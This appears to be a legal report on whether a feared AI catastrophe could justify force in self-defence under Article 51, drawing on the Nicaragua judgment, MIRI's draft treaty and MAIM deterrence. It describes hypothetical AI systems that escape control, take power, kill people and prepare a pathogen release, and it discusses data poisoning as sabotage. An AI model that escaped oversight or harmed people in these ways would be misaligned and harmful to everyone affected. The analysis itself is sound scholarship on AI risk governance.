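# Whether a Feared AI Catastrophe Can Count as an Armed Attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter

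## The rules on force between states

Article 51 of the 1945 Charter of the United Nations preserves a state's right to defend itself by force if an armed attack occurs against it. Governments and lawyers have argued since then over what counts as an armed attack, mostly with invasions, border raids and support for rebels in mind. Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone now argue that one state (the acting state) may bomb or sabotage an AI project in another (the host state) in self-defence. But the catastrophe they fear would be an accident that also killed the people who built the AI. Whether the law allows such a strike depends on rules much older than the technology, and to a surprising degree on the wording of two short articles.

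### The ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the Charter requires members to refrain in their international relations from the "threat or use of force" against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". Because the ban covers threats, an ultimatum backed by bombers also needs a legal justification. The words "international relations" limit the ban to dealings between states, so it does not apply when a government sends its own soldiers into a laboratory on its own soil.

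The case law gives little support to reading Article 2(4) so narrowly that it excludes a strike which takes no land and topples no government. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the leading judgment on force between states, the International Court of Justice recalled a case it had decided in 1949. Britain had swept Albanian waters for mines and defended the operation as a way to secure evidence for an international tribunal. Despite this respectable purpose, the Court called the claimed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" and observed that in practice only the most powerful states would enjoy it.

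Lawyers generally accept three situations in which a state may nonetheless use force on another's territory. One is consent. The Charter has no article on consent, but the usual explanation is that force a government has invited is not force against its state. In the Nicaragua case, the Court treated intervention as allowable at the request of a government but not of the opposition, because otherwise any state could intervene anywhere at any moment (paragraph 246). So if a host state asks for foreign help in shutting down a dangerous AI system, the state that helps does not need to claim self-defence.

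The second is authorisation by the Security Council, the UN body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for peace. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace under Article 39. Such decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block them.

That leaves self-defence, the only one of the three that a state can use without anyone's prior permission, provided it is itself the victim. This is probably why people who want urgent action against AI projects invoke it. Under Article 51, nothing in the Charter impairs the "inherent right" of individual self-defence (a state defending itself) or collective self-defence (a state defending another that has been attacked) "if an armed attack occurs" against a member state. The right lasts "until the Security Council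 has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security", and a state that uses it must immediately report its actions to the Council.

The answer therefore depends on the meaning of "armed attack". The Charter does not define the term, as the Court pointed out in 1986 (paragraph 176), so the text alone cannot settle whether a feared AI catastrophe qualifies.

### Where the law comes from

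Lawyers turn to other sources to fill the gap. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lists what the Court applies: treaties (such as the Charter), custom, general principles of law, and, as "subsidiary means", judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars. According to the Peace Palace Library, the international law library in The Hague, a customary rule needs both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Greeting visiting presidents with red carpets is a general practice but not a customary rule, because no state thinks the law requires it.

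A customary ban on force can exist even though states often use force. In the Nicaragua case (paragraph 186), the Court held that practice need not be perfect, provided that states generally comply and treat departures as breaches. A state that uses force and then pleads a recognised exception strengthens the rule, because it concedes that it needed a justification. The Court also cited the view of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, that the Charter's ban is a conspicuous example of *jus cogens*, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement among themselves.

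Under the judgment, however, custom may begin to change if a state relies on a new right or an unprecedented exception and other states share its view in principle (paragraph 207). A government that struck a foreign AI laboratory and invoked Article 51 would be proposing a new reading of "armed attack", and other governments' support or protest would become evidence of whether the law had changed. Arguments from scholars or worried researchers, however good, can change custom only by persuading states.

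Customary international law places two limits on self-defence that Article 51 does not state. Necessity means that force is lawful only if nothing less would stop the attack. Proportionality means that the force must not be excessive compared with the attack.

The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook* quotes Article 59 of the Court's Statute, under which a decision has "no binding force except between the parties and in respect of that particular case". The Court is not bound by its own precedents either. In practice, its judgments still have influence beyond the case at hand. When the judges find that custom contains a certain rule, they make a statement about the law for every state, and governments, tribunals and textbook writers quote it for decades. A foreign ministry that wanted to defend a strike on an AI project would have to deal with the Nicaragua judgment even if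 it disagreed with the ruling.

### The Nicaragua case

The Sandinistas took power in Nicaragua in July 1979, after the fall of President Anastasio Somoza. The United States at first supported the new government with more than $100 million in economic aid. It suspended the aid in January 1981 and ended it that April, saying that the government was helping to send arms to guerrillas in neighbouring El Salvador. Meanwhile, opponents of the Sandinistas, including former members of Somoza's National Guard, had taken up arms. They became known as the contras.

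The Court found that the United States largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one of the two main contra groups. In late 1983 or early 1984 the President authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports, and people paid by the agency laid mines at or near three of them without any official warning to shipping. American agents also helped plan and direct attacks on ports, oil installations, patrol boats and a naval base between September 1983 and April 1984. Nicaragua filed its case on 9 April 1984, the date of the last attack on the Court's list.

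The United States first argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. It lost that argument in November 1984 and announced two months later that it would take no further part. The case continued without it. A state that does not appear is still bound by the result, but the judges must satisfy themselves that the other side's claim is sound in fact and law (paragraph 28). They knew the American defence mostly from the earlier US pleadings and from public statements.

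The Court decided the case on customary law because it could not apply the Charter as a treaty. When the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction, it excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every treaty party affected by the decision was before the Court. El Salvador would be affected and was not a party to the case, so the judges held, by eleven votes to four, that the exclusion applied. The United States had argued that no separate custom on force survived beside the Charter. The Court disagreed, but noted that both sides took custom and the Charter to correspond in essentials (paragraph 188). Lawyers therefore cite the judgment as authority on Article 51 even though it rests on custom. The two bodies of law still differ in some respects. For example, only the Charter requires a state to report to the Security Council, although a failure to report may suggest that the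 state did not really believe it was acting in self-defence (paragraph 200).

On the merits, the United States pleaded collective self-defence. It argued that El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica had suffered aggression from Nicaragua and had asked for help. Secretary of State George Shultz supported this with an affidavit describing Nicaraguan training, command posts and arms shipments for the Salvadoran guerrillas, and direct attacks on Honduran and Costa Rican territory. Nicaragua called the plea a pretext and said the United States really wanted to impose its will on the country. The judges reasoned that if Nicaragua had committed an armed attack and the other conditions were met, an additional political motive would not take away the right of self-defence (paragraph 127).

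David MacMichael, a former CIA officer whom Nicaragua called as a witness, told the judges under questioning that he believed the Nicaraguan government had been involved in supplying arms in late 1980 and early 1981. The Court accepted that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the guerrillas until early 1981. It was not satisfied that the government was responsible, and it held that supplying arms to rebels would not amount to an armed attack even if the government had been. Nicaragua was responsible for some cross-border incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, but the judges had very little information about their circumstances. None of the three neighbours had behaved at the relevant time like a state that had suffered an armed attack and wanted American help.

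The International Court of Justice rejected the plea by twelve votes to three, with Judges Oda, Schwebel and Jennings against, according to its press communiqué of 27 June 1986. The Court held that the United States had broken the customary ban on force, violated Nicaragua's sovereignty and intervened unlawfully in its affairs, and that it owed reparation. The judges found that funding the contras was not in itself a use of force but was still unlawful intervention (paragraphs 228 and 242), so covert action that stays below the level of force can still be illegal.

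Nicaragua never received compensation from the United States. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, the United States also refused to take part in the proceedings on reparation, and Nicaragua dropped the claim in September 1991. *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (2017) notes that Nicaragua's letter to the Court cited agreements with Washington on Nicaragua's economic, commercial and technical development. Article 94 of the Charter obliges members to comply with judgments against them and allows the winning state to turn to the Security Council if they do not. That remedy is weak against a permanent member with a veto. The Court is unlikely to stop a determined great power, but a great power's defiance does not change what the Court has held.

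### The questions a claim must survive

Someone who says that an AI project justifies force in self-defence has to get through a series of questions:

1. Is the feared harm of the right kind and size to be an armed attack, as opposed to some other sort of disaster?
2. Must somebody have intended the harm, and did anybody?
3. Has the attack occurred, and if not, may a state act before it does? The Court left the second half of this open in 1986 because neither side had raised it (paragraph 194).
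4. Who is the attacker: the host state, a private company, or conceivably the AI system itself?
5. Which state is the victim, and if another state acts on its behalf, has the victim asked for that?

Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, but meeting both limits does not make it lawful if there was no armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found no armed attack but still assessed the American measures against these limits. It found that the main danger to El Salvador's government had passed in January 1981, months before the measures began, and that the mining and the attacks on ports were out of proportion to whatever aid the guerrillas had received. The Court explained that these findings could only make the American position worse. Even if the United States had kept strictly within both limits, its actions "would not thereby become lawful" (paragraph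 237).

That passage is a problem for the argument about AI, which is strongest on the size of the harm. If the alternative is the death of everyone, almost any strike looks proportionate, and if diplomacy has failed, it may also look necessary. But under the Court's approach, necessity and proportionality cannot make up for the lack of an armed attack. A grave danger to a state's security is also not automatically an armed attack. In discussing a 1956 treaty between the two countries, the Court said that "essential security interests" certainly extend beyond the concept of an armed attack (paragraph 224).

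Answering one of the five questions also does not settle the others. Proof that a host state controls a project does not show that the project is an attack, and a state's willingness to call itself the victim does not make up for the lack of an attacker. An adviser can still test each question separately by assuming that the others are answered in the claimant's favour. The Court did this when it assumed, for the sake of argument, that Nicaragua's government was behind the arms shipments and found that the plea still failed (paragraph 230).

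## What is feared and what force is proposed

The most developed legal version of the self-defence argument seems to be a clause in a draft treaty from November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about such systems. No government has adopted their text, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

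### The feared accident

Engineers build a modern AI system by running an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the system performs well. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues argue that a system built this way could become capable enough to take power away from humanity permanently. The system might then kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In either case, no government or company would have intended the deaths, and the people who built the system would die too.

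The drafters report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. These numbers are judgments, because there are no past cases to count. The drafters argue that even 10% is intolerable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument for government action, but it does not establish which measures a government may lawfully take on another state's territory.

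### Article XII of the draft agreement

Article XII, "Protective Actions", contains the legal argument. Its first paragraph starts from the premise that ASI would endanger the life of all people, and the parties recognise that developing it "anywhere on earth" would threaten all of them. The paragraph then invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because of the scale and speed of the danger.

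Article XII never mentions an "armed attack". It bases a right of self-defence on a threat, although Article 51 makes that right depend on an armed attack, and a treaty clause cannot turn a threat into one.

A party may act when it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to do so. The forbidden activity must therefore be under way or imminent, but the catastrophe may be years away. Some of the agreement's limits are also low. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Any cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips (16 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. A breach alone would not justify a strike,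 because the activity must be aimed at ASI and the response must be necessary and proportionate, but a party could still be entitled to act at a very early stage.

The draft permits measures such as cyber sabotage, the interdiction or seizure of chip clusters, and military action to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states should first try milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that acts may not use the operation to annex territory or change a regime, and it must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. These safeguards are sensible, and several resemble the customary limits on self-defence. But the draft does not repeat the duty in Article 51 to report immediately to the Security Council.

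Parties also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or as grounds for using force themselves. Between parties, this promise may matter more than the reference to Article 51. A state that signs has arguably consented in advance to strikes on its own data centres, and a strike made with consent doesn't need an armed attack to justify it. Lawyers disagree about how far a state can give such consent by treaty and whether it can withdraw it when it objects to a particular strike.

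Non-parties have made no such promise, yet Article XII expressly covers them. A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted them, and under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their other agreements. A state acting against a non-party would therefore have to rely on Article 51 as it stands. This gap is serious because a government that wants to build ASI has an obvious reason not to sign.

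An Executive Council would review each action. If it found an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could call for sanctions, require the offender to give up AI hardware or recommend Protective Actions against it. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states probably most able to carry out such strikes, so an acting state might well sit on the body that judges it. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the same danger, has a nearly identical article, in which the Council also reports to a conference of all parties. The Executive Council's approval would not bind the Security Council or the International Court of Justice in either version.

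Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyber operation against Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They also cite the Security Council's power to order military measures, but a state acting alone does not have that power. The other examples show that powerful states have used force or sabotage against technology they feared. These examples would help establish a legal right only if other states accepted them as lawful, and Scher and colleagues do not discuss how other governments reacted.

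### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that bids for superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, and that this expectation may deter it from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals' possible responses escalate from espionage to strikes on facilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks and describe MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist.

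Their case for sabotage is strategic and does not rest on Article 51. Forecasting what states will do requires no legal basis, but a government that adopts the forecast as policy needs one, at least for the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, because the Charter bans both the threat and the use of force.

A later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), comes closer to a legal claim. It answers Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this criticism confuses self-defence with aggression, and that other states can treat a bid for total dominance through ASI as an act of war. They cite no provision of the Charter, and "act of war" is not the test in Article 51. They also accept that few people yet see building ASI as a grave escalation,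 and they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. Norms may change, but the admission damages their case for an adviser who has to state the present law.

Hendrycks and Khoja combine two fears. The first is that a rival with sole control of ASI would quickly invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and would then dominate or destroy everyone else. This danger involves an identifiable adversary who might one day attack. The second is that people could no longer correct or stop the system, which they point out would endanger even the developer's allies. A government that relies on the first fear needs evidence about a rival's plans, but that evidence is of little use if the government actually fears an accidental loss of control. This report examines the argument based on loss of control.

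Calls to use force against data centres predate both documents. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries in a moratorium on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The idea has since reached mainstream security policy in a cautious form. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AI of roughly human ability. Wilkins (2026) covers the report under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, which is stronger than the report's recommendation to rehearse the decision. The article quotes the report's author, Jacob Stokes, as writing that a state that had fallen behind could try physical infiltration or cyberattack,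 and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions".

Armed forces have attacked data centres, but in a war that was already under way. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukrainian drones took out three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026 in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal justifications both sides gave. A state at peace with the host state must show that it may use force at all before the question of whether a data centre is a lawful target arises, because that question concerns how states may fight.

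International lawyers do not seem to have directly answered either Article XII or *Superintelligence Strategy*. The closest analysis, which predates both, is by two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who summarised it in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024). They asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They concluded that this development was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, or even a use of force, against the United States, which rules out self-defence. They had in mind a contest for economic and military advantage, so they did not consider what difference a 10% chance of extinction would make. Their work is still useful to an adviser because it deals mostly with the response.

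### Whether the response is itself a use of force

A state needs to rely on Article 51 only if the measure it plans is a use of force, so an adviser should first ask exactly what the state plans to do.

Spying is the easiest case, because a government does not have to identify an armed attack before it steals a laboratory's training plans or recruits one of its engineers as an informant. According to Corn and Jensen, no rule of international law forbids espionage as such, although it usually breaks the host state's criminal law and particular methods may break other international rules.

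Quiet cyber interference is harder to classify. A state might, for example, slip corrupted examples into the data a system learns from, so that the finished system works badly. Corn and Jensen think such data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. It could still break the rule against intervention, which the Court also applied in the Nicaragua case. An intervention is prohibited if it is coercive and concerns matters that a state may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen give more weight to the intended result than to the corruption of the data, so an operation to dictate the host state's choices is more likely to be unlawful than one that only makes a model worse.

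In their account of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use escalating sabotage to signal growing alarm and push a rival towards safer methods. But sabotage that comes with a message to change course looks more coercive than unexplained sabotage, so the more clearly an operation works as deterrence, the harder it may be to argue that it falls short of intervention.

Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate sovereignty when it is neither force nor intervention. France has said that it can, while Britain has denied that a separate sovereignty rule exists for cyber operations. Corn and Jensen's conclusion that some carefully designed operations would be lawful is therefore easier to reconcile with Britain's position than with France's.

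Destructive sabotage is probably a use of force. A common approach is to compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons. If malicious code makes a data centre's chips overheat until they burn, the damage is much the same as if an agent had planted a bomb. In the Nicaragua case the Court treated the covert mining of harbours and the attacks on oil installations as uses of force (paragraph 227). Stuxnet is the nearest cyber example, because it physically destroyed centrifuges. Many lawyers regard it as a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

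The least settled case is one in which a state's hackers delete every copy of a nearly finished AI model. It may also be the option that an acting state finds most attractive. The deletion would break no equipment and hurt nobody, but it could wipe out work that cost billions of dollars. The Dutch government said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating a cyber operation with very serious financial or economic effects as force. Other states may insist on physical damage or injury. An adviser could reasonably argue that the deletion is not a use of force, but should warn that the host state might disagree and respond accordingly.

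A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force on any serious view, even if it kills nobody. Armed seizure of chips inside the host state very probably is too. Without the host state's consent or the Security Council's authorisation, these measures must be justified as self-defence under Article 51.

A state that has suffered an unlawful act may also respond with a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would otherwise be illegal, to make the wrongdoer stop. Corn and Jensen considered countermeasures as a basis for cyber operations but found that AI research is in most cases not an unlawful intervention, so the required unlawful act is usually missing. Even when there is one, a countermeasure could not justify a missile strike, because countermeasures cannot involve force.

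The adviser should apply the same definition of force to the proposed sabotage and the feared harm. If deleting a company's model is not force because it causes no physical damage, then an AI system that deletes another state's records has not used force either. A government may be tempted to define force narrowly for its own sabotage and broadly for the harm it fears, but its opponents would quickly notice the inconsistency.

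### Four scenarios

The following hypothetical cases differ in whether anyone has died, who runs the system, and whether anything resembles a hostile purpose. Their facts stay the same in the later analysis.

1. The feared training run. A company in the host state is training a new AI system, and the run will end in 90 days. The acting state's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone at 10%. The company puts it at 0.1%. Nobody has been harmed. With a world population of about eight billion, the two estimates imply 800 million and 8 million expected deaths, so even the company's figure is alarming if anyone takes it literally. The acting state could try to corrupt the training data, which is probably not force but might only delay the run. A missile would be more reliable, and it would require a justification under Article 51.

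2. The escaped system. A company has lost control of an AI system, which now runs on rented machines in 12 states. The system has brought down a power grid abroad, and 400 people have died. Nobody ordered this. Deleting the system's copies remotely might stay below the level of force. Bombing the machines would not, and the bombs would fall in states whose only connection with the disaster may be that a business there rents out computers.

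3. The malfunctioning military system. The host state's autonomous cyber defence malfunctions and hits another state's air traffic control, killing 60 people. The system belongs to a state, but no official chose the target or wanted the deaths. The injured state could block the incoming traffic on its own networks without using force against anyone. If it bombed the command centre from which the system runs, it would need to rely on self-defence.

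4. The hostile system. Investigators observe an AI system that nobody controls preparing to release a pathogen. It runs on servers in several states, including the acting state. No person or government directs it, and the release has not happened. The acting state can cut the power to the servers on its own soil without any question under Article 2(4), and it can ask the other states to do the same. It needs a legal basis for force only if it wants to destroy servers in a state that refuses, or that cannot act in time.

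## Whether the harm is of the kind and size of an armed attack

An armed attack must reach a certain size, and the harm must also be of a certain kind, namely harm done by force in the Charter's sense. Lawyers seldom need to separate the two requirements, because an invasion meets both. In two of the four scenarios nobody has died yet. In the other two, 400 and 60 people have died, and the catastrophe that the acting state fears from the training run would kill everyone. The dispute over a feared AI catastrophe is mainly about whether the harm is of the right kind, since its size is hardly in question.

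### How grave the force must be

The size test comes from the Nicaragua case, in which the International Court of Justice distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms (paragraph 191). A state can therefore suffer a use of force without suffering an armed attack. Sending armed bands into another state, for example, can be an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than "a mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out (paragraph 195).

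The Court did not say how many deaths or how much damage an armed attack requires. Cyber operations have made governments reconsider the question, and *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) surveys the views they have published. (The *jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force.) According to the African Union's 55 members, scale includes the duration of an attack, its targets and the weapons used, while effects means the extent of the damage. These definitions help an adviser organise the facts, but they don't set a threshold. The threshold may not be very high, since in a 2003 case between Iran and the United States the Court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could be enough.

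A state that suffers unlawful force below the threshold can protest, impose sanctions or take proportionate countermeasures, but it has no right of self-defence. The Court held that other states may not use force on its behalf (paragraph 249).

The United States has long rejected this distinction between force and armed attack. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force, and that deadly force need not cross a further threshold. The response must still be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam call the American position an outlier because no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations.

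The American view is less useful for justifying a strike on an AI project than it first appears. It is the most permissive position available on size, since even a small use of force is enough, but somebody must still have used force unlawfully. A government that adopts this view must therefore still show that the harm is of the right kind.

Several small incidents can also add up to one armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study sponsored by NATO's cyber defence centre, accepts this for related operations by one originator or by several acting in concert. France and Singapore agree. This could matter if copies of one AI system caused many minor failures in different places, though it would be odd to call an uncontrolled program an "originator" before deciding whether it can be an attacker at all.

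### Whether force needs a weapon

In its advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) said that the Charter's rules cover "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed" (paragraph 39). On this view, a state can use force with a pathogen or computer code as well as with soldiers and explosives.

That sentence means that the type of weapon is irrelevant once there is a use of force. An event can still do as much damage as a weapon without being a use of force.

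Governments' statements on cyber operations are probably the best evidence of how they would classify harm done by software. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, every state that has addressed the question looks at an operation's consequences. The Netherlands, for example, holds that whether the ban on force applies depends on the effects, regardless of how they are produced. The United States compares the physical damage with what a bomb or missile would do.

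States broadly agree that operations that kill people or destroy things on a large scale can be armed attacks. Poland lists permanent and significant damage to a power plant, an aircraft accident and a collision between ships as examples of force. Norway says an operation that crashes an aircraft may be an armed attack, depending on its scale and effects.

A growing group of states would also treat a serious loss of function as an armed attack, even without physical damage. Singapore gives the example of a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure. Ireland and Italy also include disruption of infrastructure, although Ireland requires an impact comparable to a conventional assault. France warns that a loss of function may not qualify if its effects are limited or reversible. A power cut of a few hours would therefore be a weak basis for claiming self-defence, unless it caused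 deaths.

Purely economic harm is the most doubtful case. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage, and it is the only state to have said so clearly. Norway and Denmark have said only that severe economic disruption might be a use of force, which is a lower category. Finland has asked for more discussion of whether the collapse of a financial system could be an armed attack. The Netherlands is open to a broad view of force, but concedes that states have not agreed to treat an operation as an armed attack when it causes no deaths, physical damage or destruction. If an AI system ruined a country's banks without hurting anyone, that country would have a weak claim to have suffered an armed attack, and the claim would rely heavily on the French position.

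The *Tallinn Manual* lists factors for judging borderline uses of force, including severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, military character and state involvement. The last two would count against treating an accident at a private AI company as a use of force. But severity is the only factor that can be decisive by itself, and a catastrophe that kills everyone could hardly be more severe. This is the best support that the law on cyber operations gives for counting a feared AI catastrophe as an armed attack.

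The support is still limited, because these governments and experts were discussing operations. They assumed that someone had broken into a system or sabotaged it, and asked whether using code was equivalent to using a bomb. Germany's statement refers to "malicious cyber operations", and the United States lists the actor's intent among the relevant factors, although most of the *Tallinn* experts thought intent irrelevant to whether an operation is an armed attack. Comparing effects works well for judging how serious an operation is, but is much less suited to deciding whether a disaster was an operation at all.

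Scholars who want a broader test still tend to require a hostile act. Hines, in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks*, argues that an act need not cause physical damage to count as force or to be grave enough for an armed attack. Under this proposal, a state could defend itself if it had clear and convincing evidence that a hostile act had fundamentally compromised infrastructure it needs to function as a state, or was about to do so. This would help a state whose tax system or hospitals an enemy had disabled, but would do little for a state that feared another country's badly designed product.

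### Disasters that are not attacks

An event's effects cannot be the only test of whether it is an armed attack, because an accident can cause the same damage as an attack. New Zealand considers that a cyber operation would be an armed attack if it disabled a nuclear reactor's cooling and so caused serious damage and loss of life. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 destroyed a reactor, killed people and spread fallout over much of Europe, yet no state seems to have claimed a right of self-defence against the Soviet Union.

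Other disasters kill far more people than most border raids. Heat killed more than 61,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2022, according to a study cited in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* (Martin and Moore, 2025). Epidemics can kill even more. The Security Council called the 2014 Ebola outbreak a threat to the peace, but it can make that finding without an armed attack.

Martin and Moore regard it as settled that "force" in Article 2(4) means military force, and an armed attack is a grave form of that. The drafters of the Charter left out economic pressure, even though an embargo can do more harm than a skirmish. Factory smoke that drifts over a border may breach other rules, and the state it harms may be able to claim compensation, but the smoke is not military force.

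Cyber operations have loosened this definition, and in *Atmospheric Intervention?* (2020), the American law professor Craig Martin examines whether climate change could loosen it further. He imagines a Brazilian government in 2030 that lets loggers clear the Amazon and builds new coal-fired power stations in defiance of its climate commitments. Sanctions fail, and the Security Council cannot agree on anything stronger. An American destroyer then fires five cruise missiles at a power plant complex when few workers are likely to be there. Martin doesn't recommend such strikes, but he predicts that as climate damage grows, governments will come under pressure to reinterpret the law to permit them.

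Martin argues that, under present law, a state that bombed the power stations would be responding to an excessive contribution to a risk, not to an armed attack, whether actual, imminent or in the distant future. The harm would emerge gradually all over the world, and every state would have contributed to it, including the one that fired the missiles. Even if Canada recklessly expanded its production of oil from tar sands, Mexico would struggle to show that Canadian emissions were the proximate cause of any particular threat to Mexican security. Martin concludes that self-defence could cover such cases only if states replaced the requirement of an armed attack with a new trigger, and he thinks that arguments for this should be rejected outright.

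Some of these objections are weaker when applied to AI. A dangerous training run has one developer and a known location, and most states contribute nothing to it. If the resulting system killed everyone, the blame would not be divided among 190 countries. The harm might also come quickly. These are real differences from climate change, but the comparison still holds on the central point, because an unfinished AI system, like a coal-fired power station, is a source of risk that its owner runs for its own purposes.

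Geoengineering is a closer comparison. In stratospheric aerosol injection, a state would spread sulphur dioxide or a similar substance high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The technique is cheap enough for many states to use alone, and it could disrupt a monsoon that another country depends on for food. Like an AI project, it would be a single identifiable programme that its sponsor considers beneficial but that could have terrible consequences for everyone else.

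Martin and Moore conclude that current law would prohibit a state from attacking such a programme on its own initiative, but they expect some governments to try anyway. They note that few lawyers twenty years ago would have accepted a cyber operation as an armed attack, and that the change "opens the door" to treating other non-military acts with large enough effects in the same way. The comparison with cyber operations is the most promising argument for a government that wants to extend Article 51 to AI. But other states accepted the cyber cases because they assumed a hostile operation, and the government would have to persuade them to drop that assumption. It could expect little help from the International Court of Justice, which stressed in 1996 that it states the existing law and does not legislate (paragraph 18).

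Martin and Moore also cite the ENMOD convention, a 1970s treaty that restricts modifying the environment for hostile purposes. They think it is only a small step from seeing hostile use as a threat to national security to seeing reckless disregard for other countries the same way. They may be right about how governments perceive threats, but the treaty is weak evidence that hostility doesn't matter, because it covers only hostile use.

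Little has been written on this question. Nevitt (2020), in *Climate Change*, responded to Martin by asking what the link between climate and security means for international law and institutions. His later work is among the writings on whether the Security Council could treat climate change as a threat to the peace, which would not require finding an armed attack. Meisels (2025), in *Environmental Ethics of War*, asks whether environmental harm can justify going to war, and remarks that just war theorists have written little on the subject. Her question is moral, and a good moral case for war would not by itself satisfy Article 51.

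### The scenarios

The malfunctioning military system comes closest to an armed attack. Deaths from a disruption of air traffic control are much like Norway's example of an aircraft crash. The system is also military, so even a lawyer who thinks an armed attack must involve some sort of weapon could accept that the harm is of the right kind. The 60 deaths are probably enough to meet the size test, although the host state might object that a single brief malfunction is equivalent to a frontier incident. If the United States were the victim, it would not need to answer that objection.

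The 400 deaths make size an easier question in the case of the escaped system. Bombing a power grid would be force, and most governments would say the same of a cyber operation with similar results. An adviser should find out how the system brought the grid down. If it broke into the control software, the event closely resembles the cyber operations states have already discussed. If it drew so much electricity that the grid failed, the event looks more like an industrial accident. In either case, the acting state still has to explain how an event nobody ordered can be a use of force.

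The hostile system has not released its pathogen, so there are no effects to measure yet. A release could cause enormous harm. It would also resemble an attack more than an ordinary epidemic does, because a pathogen is a weapon when somebody uses it as one, and under the 1996 opinion the choice of weapon is irrelevant. Whether an AI system can count as the user of a weapon is a separate problem.

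The feared training run is the weakest candidate for an armed attack. A computer in the host state is adjusting numbers, and the acting state has suffered no death, damage or loss of function. The 800 million expected deaths its lawyers might cite are a probability multiplied by a population, whereas the Court's phrase "scale and effects" refers to what an operation does. Martin similarly criticises the doctrine of preventive self-defence that the United States put forward around the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because it kept armed attack as the trigger in name but in practice replaced it with a calculation of unacceptable risk.

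Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty has the same weakness. Extinction would pass any test of size that a court or government has proposed, but size alone does not make a harm an armed attack. A large enough asteroid impact would pass the same tests, and nobody would call it an armed attack.

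## Whether an accident can be an armed attack

Because people make AI systems, a government that fears a catastrophe could argue that the harm, unlike an asteroid strike, would be somebody's act even if nobody wanted it. This argument depends in part on whether intention matters under the law on the use of force.

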